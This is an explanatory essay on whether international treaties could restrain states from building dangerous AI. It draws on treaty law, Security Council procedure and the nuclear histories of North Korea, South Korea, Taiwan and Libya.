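# Can international treaties stop states from developing dangerous AI?

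## What a treaty can and cannot bind a state to do

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a deal between governments about what they, and the companies and laboratories they govern, may build or do with AI systems. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed many agreements that would restrict the most dangerous systems. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals and the usual reasons for them in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. One reason is that the hardware for advanced AI comes from a global supply chain, so checking compliance takes international cooperation. Others are that harm from AI would cross borders, and that governments competing without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up with one another.

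The hard case is a state that may not want an agreement, such as North Korea, which might refuse to sign an AI treaty, or might sign it and then build the forbidden system in secret. The treaty by itself would do very little to prevent either. Most of the pressure on such a state comes from outside the treaty, from governments that control something it needs or from the United Nations (UN) Security Council. Whether that pressure is enough depends a good deal on what the treaty forbids.

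### Consent

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the rules for treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without that state's consent. States that have consented are called parties, and all others are non-parties, including those that joined and later left. The parties can write duties for a non-party into the text, but under Article 35 those duties bind it only if it expressly accepts them in writing. If 190 governments banned superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) by treaty and North Korea did not join, North Korea could build it without violating that treaty.

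Many treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, a formal step after signing that usually needs domestic approval. Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but the signatory can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

Other states also cannot lawfully use military force to make a government sign. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if someone procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. The article does not cover trade sanctions or offers of aid, which are what governments mostly use to get a reluctant state to sign.

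A treaty rule can bind non-parties without their consent in one way, by becoming customary law under Article 38. This is a slow process that requires wide and consistent conduct by states that regard the rule as law. States have no such practice of restraining their AI development.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must perform a treaty in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use their domestic law to justify a failure to do so (Article 27). If one party commits a serious breach, the default remedy is that the others may suspend or terminate the treaty (Article 60). This deters cheating fairly well in a trade agreement, because the violator loses its market access. In a ban on dangerous AI, however, it would allow the other states to build the AI too once one state had started. Drafters who want a better remedy have to write it into the treaty.

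### The Security Council and its veto

No world police force enforces treaties. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory or independence. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can act only after determining that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications, and may authorise military action if it considers those inadequate. The Council has no army, so member states supply the forces under special agreements that each of them must ratify. Its orders also bind UN members that stayed out of the AI treaty, because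 every member accepted the Charter when it joined. This is the only way other states can impose a legal duty on a state determined to stay out of the treaty.

According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, an enforcement decision by the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An abstention by one of the five does not block it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, could therefore each block sanctions against themselves. The Council could at most act against states outside the five, and only if none of the five chose to protect them.

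A government that lost the vote and still attacked a foreign data centre would have to justify the attack as self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a computer model would count as an armed attack only on a very strained reading.

### Participation, verification, enforcement, withdrawal

People who argue that AI treaties "don't work" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

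A treaty can fail because a state that matters never joins. Better inspectors would not help, since they have no right to enter that state. Making membership more attractive or penalizing states that stay out might help.

Verification means checking that other parties keep to the treaty, using tools such as inspections, sensors and satellites. It fails when a party cheats undetected, and AI makes it harder. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of how states could make credible promises about AI, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which monitoring close enough to reassure a rival may also expose military or commercial secrets to it. Parties may also exploit loopholes, keeping to the treaty's wording while defeating its purpose. The study proposes building AI agents that obey their government except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. This could help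 two wary governments that both want a deal. It would do much less about a government that means to cheat, because someone would still have to verify that the agents it runs are of this kind.

Enforcement covers the measures, from sanctions to force, taken against a state that breaks or rejects a rule. It fails when a violation is widely known but nobody does enough about it. Pearce points out in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that private companies are likely to develop the AI, a complication that weapons treaties mostly lack. A cap on computing power would have to cover firms and individual researchers as well as governments. A firm could do its forbidden work in a lax country and sell the result in a strict one. Pearce therefore looks to the International Criminal Court, which already applies international rules to individuals, for lessons on jurisdiction and on compelling other countries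 to cooperate. Such a court might deter a company with customers abroad, but where the state runs the laboratory, arrests would depend on police who work for that same state.

A treaty can fail without being broken, because a state may be able to withdraw legally. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave in whatever way the treaty allows. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires at least twelve months' notice. The protection this notice gives depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to obtain the forbidden capability after it stops complying. A year's warning leaves the other parties time to react if breakout takes three years, but may come too late if it takes four months, particularly when the state did most of the preparation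 while still a member in good standing. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

### Which capabilities, and how to draw the line

The dangerous capabilities at issue are superintelligence, automated AI research (AI systems building better AI systems), and skill at cyberattacks or at helping people make biological weapons. To enforce a treaty that forbids systems with these capabilities, inspectors would need a test for each one, and the tests are weak. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably, and that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does not consider its own evaluations able to certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that failing a test is more informative than passing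 one. A model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably harmless in that area, but a model that passes may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A government accused of a violation on the basis of such a test could therefore dispute the result.

Most proposals therefore would regulate the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for regulation ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference, which suggests that training computation is only a loose measure of danger.

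A treaty's limit on computation also has to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. Under one proposal, the parties would meet annually in Geneva to review the limit, and some researchers favor revising it every couple of months. But under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it unless the treaty provides otherwise. A workable AI treaty would probably have to bind those parties too, so governments would be agreeing in advance to limits they had not seen.

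### Training a model and using one

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, withhold it and measure it. Limits on chip sales, inspections of data centres and caps on FLOP (the number of calculations used) all apply to training.

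Using an existing model takes far less than developing one. A government can buy access through a front company or steal the trained parameters. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. A quota on chips cannot remove a copy that North Korea, for example, has already downloaded. Controlling use requires companies to screen their customers and guard their parameters, rules about what developers may publish, and better defences against the attacks themselves.

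Controls on training would work better against some dangerous capabilities than others. They could in principle stop a state from acquiring superintelligence, because nobody has trained one yet. They may not prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, which could use existing models. Automated AI research involves both training and running models, since someone must first train a capable model and then run many copies of it to design its successor.

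Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold on computation should count only a model's initial training or also later improvements and the running of the model. If a developer can make a model more capable after its initial training, a system that was legal when that training ended may later gain capabilities the treaty was meant to prevent.

### How many states have to cooperate

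Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, is useful here because it examines how individual contributions to public goods combine. Public goods are benefits that a whole group enjoys, whoever paid for them. Economists had usually assumed that contributions simply add up, so that if each member *i* contributes *xᵢ*, the group gets *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*. Saving water in a drought works this way, since every litre saved helps and one careless household does little harm.

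Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest contribution, *X* = min(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*). Hirshleifer's illustration is a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Similarly, if eleven tenants lock the front door of a block of flats but the twelfth props it open, anyone can get in. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, *X* = max(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*). For example, a family that has lost its car keys on a beach needs only one person to find them.

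AI calls for a fourth case, in which a few suppliers hold something everyone else needs. If only two shops in a town sell fireworks and both refuse to serve teenagers, it hardly matters what the teenagers want. But the shops depend on each other, since either can undo the other's refusal by selling. The arrangement also lasts only until a third shop opens or somebody learns to make fireworks at home.

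Hirshleifer also found that groups underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in the laboratory. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who shirks reduces their own benefit along with everyone else's, so they gain nothing by leaving the work to others.

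This offers little reassurance, because the reasoning holds only if every member wants the good. A government that would like to be the only one with a forbidden AI system wants the joint effort to fail, and under the weakest-link rule it can cause that failure alone.

### What exists now

None of the main international instruments on AI, as of December 2026, limits how capable a state's AI may become.

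The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the closest to a binding agreement. The Council of Europe (2026), a European human rights organisation, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), excludes national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights or democracy. The convention would therefore not cover a military laboratory training a superintelligence, and it might not cover a private one until the system was released. The closest thing to a prohibition is Article 16, which requires each party to assess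 whether to ban certain *uses* of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Even these duties are not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and no date of entry into force. It lists only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States signed in September 2024, but the R Street Institute explained that the Senate still had to take it up. China, Russia and North Korea have not signed.

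The president of the UN General Assembly counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the general debate of September 2026, up from five in the debate four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). At the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres urged work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Two months later, an Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI governance. The draft dealt with non-military AI in economic development and with support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Although a General Assembly text can only make recommendations, the committee was divided, approving the draft by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union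 both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

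## North Korea and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

No treaty yet limits AI capabilities, so evidence on how a determined state behaves under such a ban must come from older technologies. North Korea joined the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, broke it, left it and built nuclear weapons. Other governments knew about much of this at the time.

### The bargain and its exit clause

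The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* treats its parties unequally. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise not to transfer them or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology if it accepts safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

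The disarmament promise has no deadline, and the states without weapons have complained about this for decades. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. A state can also get partway to a weapon while keeping to the treaty, because much of the equipment and knowledge for civilian nuclear power is useful for making bombs.

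Article X lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. No one else has to approve that decision. The party must describe the events in a notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance. The Council can respond during that time, but the article does not oblige it to. The article also does not require a departing state to give back what it acquired as a member.

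### Discovery and the first withdrawal notice

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition for selling it power reactors. Article III required North Korea's safeguards agreement to be in force within eighteen months, but it took more than six years, until April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). By then, a reactor North Korea had built at Yongbyon, of a type well suited to making plutonium, had been running since 1986 with no inspectors present.

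Within months of arriving, inspectors found signs that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared. North Korea had reported how much plutonium it had separated from used reactor fuel. Separation leaves waste whose composition should match the plutonium that came out, and the inspectors' analysis showed that it did not.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, explained that separating larger quantities of plutonium could leave thousands of cubic metres of waste, which only proper storage facilities could hold. Two sites at Yongbyon looked as if they might hold the missing waste, and someone had covered and landscaped one of them in the autumn of 1992. North Korea refused access to both, saying they were military sites. In a paper circulated by the UN (1995), it argued that it had to accept nuclear inspections but had no duty to open military sites, and that demanding access to them amounted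 to telling it to disarm. Inspectors under an AI treaty would probably hear the same argument if they asked to enter a military data centre.

In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, the procedure for gaining access to sites a state has not offered to show. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. According to a UN account of the crisis, the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to comply. It imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

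In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence. By examining the fuel as it came out, inspectors could have determined whether it was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed, or whether an earlier load had already been used to make plutonium. In June North Korea withdrew from the IAEA, though the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement still bound the country.

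### The Agreed Framework

A visit to Pyongyang by former US president Jimmy Carter defused the crisis, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, its plutonium separation plant and the construction of two much larger reactors, and eventually to dismantle them all. The United States agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors, which were less convenient for making bomb material, and for shipments of heavy fuel oil in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

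Under the deal, North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years and never finished the two larger reactors, which could have supplied a far bigger arsenal. The treaty alone had not achieved this. But the framework did not require North Korea to satisfy inspectors about its nuclear activities before 1992 until the key components of the new reactors were due to arrive. The IAEA held seventeen rounds of technical talks with North Korea and made no progress on the main issues. The roughly 8,000 fuel rods unloaded in 1994, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, also stayed in the country under seal.

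In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. North Korea later denied having admitted this, though in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. The consortium building the new reactors stopped the oil shipments. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras at Yongbyon, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out.

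### Withdrawal on a day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It argued that it had already served almost all of its three months' notice in 1993, and so gave other countries only one more day. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) describes this argument and reports that the NPT's parties had still issued no statement about the withdrawal. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

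The legal dispute made little practical difference. In February 2003 the IAEA again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which discussed the case that April and took no action. North Korea separated the plutonium from the stored fuel rods and, on 9 October 2006, tested its first nuclear device.

A full three months' notice would hardly have changed this, because North Korea already had a reactor, a plant for separating plutonium and the stored fuel rods when it withdrew, and only the last stages remained. A longer notice period in an AI treaty would give more warning, but it could also hold back parties that are keeping to the rules. Finke considers a party that needs to leave because an outsider that was well behind has acquired enough chips to draw roughly level with the leading parties. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke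 recommends four months' notice, which is short enough for the parties to stay ahead. This is only a month longer than the NPT's notice period, and it would have to be shorter if data centres could be built faster.

### How UN sanctions tightened

North Korea remained bound by the Security Council's orders after leaving the NPT because it was still a UN member. In Resolution 1718, adopted five days after the first test, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons. Over the next eleven years, the Council added to the sanctions after most major tests. China and Russia voted for every resolution in the table.

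| Resolution | Came after | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and sales of luxury goods; freezes assets of listed people and firms |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Bans all arms exports; calls on states to inspect suspicious cargo; creates a panel of experts to monitor compliance |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Blocks payments and cash transfers that could help the weapons programmes |
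| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Requires inspection of all cargo to and from the country; restricts coal and iron exports, with an exemption for "livelihood purposes" |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Caps coal exports at about $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever is lower |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two intercontinental missile tests | Bans exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood outright |
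| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Bans textile exports and joint ventures; stops new permits for workers abroad; limits oil imports |
| 2397 (December 2017) | A longer-range missile test | Cuts refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year; bans sales of machinery, vehicles and metals to North Korea; orders its workers home within two years |

For the first decade, the sanctions mostly targeted weapons, the money and parts for them, and luxury goods for the leadership, while ordinary trade continued. The resolutions of 2016 and 2017 targeted the country's income and sharply reduced its exports. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimated North Korea's exports at $2.8 billion in 2016, $1.8 billion in 2017 and about $240 million in 2018, a fall of more than 90 per cent in two years. Imports fell less, from about $3.7 billion in 2016 to $2.6 billion in 2018, and the country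 had to cover the difference with its reserves and with earnings not recorded in trade statistics.

### Why the programme survived

If the sanctions were meant to make North Korea give up its weapons, they failed. SIPRI estimates that by January 2026 it had assembled about 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 30 more. That is 30 more assembled warheads than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). All such figures are uncertain because the IAEA has had no access since 2009, when North Korea expelled its inspectors for the second time. The agency now relies on satellite images and open sources. It used these to conclude that North Korea had built another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant in the autumn of 2026, ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported. Another plant, at Kangson near the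 capital, apparently started operating in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

Timing explains part of the failure. North Korea had already tested five nuclear devices when the Council finally banned its coal exports. Sanctions that might have made the government hesitate before its first test were now supposed to make it give up a finished arsenal, a much larger demand.

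The programme also needed fairly little from abroad. The Soviet Union helped found the Yongbyon complex, but from 1979 North Korea built its own reactor there, and plants to process ore and make fuel. The reactor runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enriched fuel. No small group of suppliers could shut it down by refusing to sell. Advanced AI chips are very different in this respect, and North Korea's AI work depends on foreign hardware.

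North Korea's leaders treat the weapons as insurance against invasion, and they can pass the economic harm of sanctions on to a population that cannot vote them out. Kim Jong Un has offered to return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea as a nuclear state, so the weapons would not be up for negotiation. In October 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson responded to a statement by eleven countries and the European Union by declaring that sanctions would not affect this status, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A sanctioned government would probably say this whether or not the sanctions hurt, but North Korea's conduct over twenty years is better evidence, and it also suggests that sanctions will not make the country give up its weapons.

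The sanctions probably slowed North Korea's nuclear programme and made it more expensive, and they may have discouraged other governments from following its example. But nobody can know what arsenal North Korea would have built without them.

### China and Russia

Most of North Korea's legal trade is with China, so the sanctions could only be as tight as China made them. Chinese leaders dislike the nuclear programme, but they fear a collapse on their border more. This largely explains why China accepted sanctions on weapons early and sanctions on coal late, and why the first coal restriction had a "livelihood" exemption wide enough for most of the trade to continue. China agreed to much tighter sanctions in 2017, when North Korea was testing missiles and the United States was threatening war.

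That agreement did not last. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the sanctions again. Both have argued for easing them on humanitarian grounds, and both blame the United States and its allies for the tension, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia had its own reason to oppose the sanctions after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it needed ammunition, and later troops, that North Korea could supply. Buying arms from North Korea violates Resolution 1874, which Russia had voted for. Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty in 2024.

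In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel had published detailed reports on violations for fifteen years, and it closed at the end of April. Russia could do this alone because the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. The sanctions have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. To protect monitoring in the same way, drafters of an AI agreement could give its inspectors a mandate that continues until the parties vote to end it.

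Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement in October 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its reports cover North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its cyber operations and, in MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the workers it sends abroad. The team draws on information from its member governments and open sources, and it gave 35 countries advance notice of the labour report. It has the advantage that it can operate without Russia's consent. But Security Council Report notes that some Council members consider it less authoritative than a body the Council created. China and Russia, whose conduct matters most, are not members and can dismiss its findings as the work of North Korea's adversaries.

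Enforcement of sanctions on North Korea has become patchy. A Seoul human rights group and a British research firm allege that the country's coal and mineral exports have rebounded through a shipping network running through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). Other states still act against the trade. Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, according to a US memorandum that cited the seizures as part of an American effort to strengthen Cambodia's enforcement (Kim, *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says*, NK News, 2026). A trading partner of Cambodia's size can make evasion more expensive, but it cannot make up for weak enforcement by China.

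### Did the treaty fail?

Critics of the NPT can cite this history as proof that the treaty is a "scrap of paper". North Korea wanted the bomb, joined the treaty late and under pressure, hid its plutonium, and left when it could no longer hide it. At each stage, enforcement depended on governments that disagreed about what to do.

The treaty's defenders can answer that the inspectors did their job. They caught North Korea within months of arriving, fourteen years before its first test. The failure came afterwards, when governments had the information but could not agree on a response. In Iraq, however, inspectors missed a secret programme even though the country was an NPT party. Coalition forces discovered it after the 1991 Gulf War, when it was perhaps less than a year from a test. The IAEA then began to check for hidden sites as well as declared ones, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation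 Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

The essay also looks at the wider record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens could build them. Three of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the NPT. More than 190 states have signed it, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no state has managed to produce a nuclear weapon while under its safeguards. (North Korea comes closest to an exception, and it left before it tested.)

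These numbers cannot show that the treaty caused the restraint, because most countries never wanted nuclear weapons. If such countries join because they give up nothing they want by joining, comparing members with non-members will make the treaty look more effective than it is. Six of thirteen statistical studies found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

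Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT, as a proxy for its attitude to nuclear weapons. They then paired observations, each covering one country in one year, that were similar on this and other variables but differed in whether the country had joined the treaty. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, nearly a sixfold difference.

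Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it. Two countries may look identical in the data while one of them has privately decided to build. If governments with such plans tended to stay out of the treaty, some of the restraint attributed to it came from the members' own preferences. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that a hidden factor would have to be very large to reverse the direction of their result, though a smaller one could still shrink the estimated effect considerably. Few countries have ever sought the bomb, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can also change the estimate.

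Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, contend that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, so some of the argument rests on a false choice. A country may join when it has no interest in nuclear weapons and acquire one later, under a new government or a new threat. By then it has inspectors in its reactors, and expelling them would reveal its plans. Taiwan, South Korea and Libya all stopped weapons programmes under outside pressure, which is easier to organise when a programme is exposed early. It seems most plausible that the NPT held some states back, though probably by less than the sixfold figure suggests, and that it could not stop a government willing to accept almost any penalty.

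How reassuring the NPT's record is for AI depends on how many failures the world can tolerate. A treaty that holds the number of nuclear states to nine instead of 25 does a great deal of good, because each additional arsenal adds to the danger. A ban on superintelligence is closer to a case where one determined state can undo everyone else's restraint. The commentary on the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this comparison. It credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as exceptions, and argues that a single superintelligence built outside the proposed treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

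## Taiwan, South Korea and Libya: weapons programmes stopped by political pressure

South Korea, Taiwan and Libya each began a secret nuclear weapons programme and later gave it up, and no country invaded or bombed them to make them stop. All three had ratified the NPT by the time they gave up their programmes. But the treaty did less to stop them than pressure from a few governments, above all the United States, that could take away something each country needed.

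### South Korea

Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, wanted a bomb because he doubted that the United States would keep defending his country. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) dates Park's authorisation of the weapons programme to late 1974.

American officials found out about South Korea's nuclear weapons programme largely by watching what it tried to buy. One of the declassified cables collected in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) records a French diplomat confirming that France was negotiating to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Americans calculated that a year of uninterrupted operation would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about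 three Nagasaki-type bombs. South Korea said the plant was for study and asked why Japan could have one. In September and October 1975, it refused American requests to cancel the purchase.

In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) recommended pressing South Korea harder. The United States would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a South Korean power reactor and refuse to let South Korea reprocess American fuel. They did not propose threatening the military alliance. They thought South Korea was partly bluffing, and that South Korea believed the Americans were bluffing too. They conceded that American leverage would shrink if South Korea could buy reactors elsewhere.

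France and Canada were the obvious alternatives, and both cooperated. A French official had said that reprocessing sales made little money, and that France would accept a cancellation if the manufacturer recovered its termination costs. Canada was about to sell South Korea a reactor and had already used the sale to get South Korea to ratify the NPT. Twelve days before the 26 January 1976 deadline for signing the reactor deal, South Korea's deputy prime minister told the American ambassador that his government had come a "long way" towards dropping the French plant. He also said he was worried that Canada might not sign, according to a cable that the State Department (1976) forwarded to Ottawa. South Korea ended the French negotiations that month. The Americans had also offered incentives, including support for talks on a reprocessing plant that several countries in the region would share.

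The military's own weapons work continued until December 1976. Park suspended it after American officials told his ministers that it put the alliance itself at risk, a threat that Habib and Lord had held back a year earlier. Hayes and Moon give further reasons. The warhead designers had squabbled and made little progress, and the United States had reassured Park with a huge show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border that August. South Korea had little to dismantle because it had never received the plant.

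A month later, President Carter ordered American nuclear weapons and an infantry division out of South Korea. South Korea continued some sensitive work, partly in response, but by June 1978 the CIA could find no evidence that it was designing a weapon or trying to acquire reprocessing technology.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's government started its nuclear weapons programme in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test. Cheung explains in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that the government wanted to be able to build bombs quickly and did not plan to keep a stockpile, which would have been harder to hide. An article held by the National Security Archive says the government aimed to be able to build a bomb within a few months, presumably too little time for China or the United States to intervene.

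*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents how the United States got Taiwan to stop its nuclear weapons work several times. In 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant, and warned Taiwan that it was risking American nuclear cooperation. The foreign minister said Taiwan had dropped the idea. In 1976 embassy reports and an IAEA inspection again pointed to reprocessing work, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to end it. Within months, Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the same technology.

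Early in 1977 an inspector found that the safeguards did not cover one exit from the fuel pond of the institute's research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, which was the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. No longer satisfied with a promise, the Carter administration asked Taiwan to shut the reactor down, hand over its plutonium, end all work leading to weapons-usable material, and avoid any other activity that the United States considered useful for a bomb. Taiwan closed a laboratory that could have produced small amounts of plutonium, ended the Dutch deal and stopped the reactor, which it later restarted under American conditions. American teams came back to inspect, and when they found signs of secret uranium enrichment in 1978, Chiang, by then president, gave another assurance but complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion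 which few other countries would tolerate."

Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, became a CIA informant in 1984, and his evidence showed that the work had continued. The CIA took him and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988. Chiang died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the programme. American specialists dismantled a plant for separating plutonium, which had not yet produced any, and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used fuel. The reactor shut down as well. By then the United States had been extracting promises for fifteen years from Taiwan's government, which depended on it for protection.

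### Libya

Unlike Taiwan and South Korea, Libya was not an American client. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had ratified the NPT in 1975. From the 1990s he bought centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium), uranium and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Few people in Libya could use any of this, and much of the equipment was still in its packaging when foreign experts saw it.

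The pressure on Libya had begun over terrorism. The United States banned almost all trade with it in 1986. In 1992 the UN Security Council cut its air links and arms supplies because it would not hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya handed them over in 1999 and later agreed to compensate the victims' families, and the Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003. The American sanctions remained and kept American companies and equipment out of Libya's ageing oil industry.

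In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that they wanted to talk about their weapons. British and American spies had already penetrated Khan's network, and in October Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December, Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month, the United States flew out the bomb design and about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. It lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

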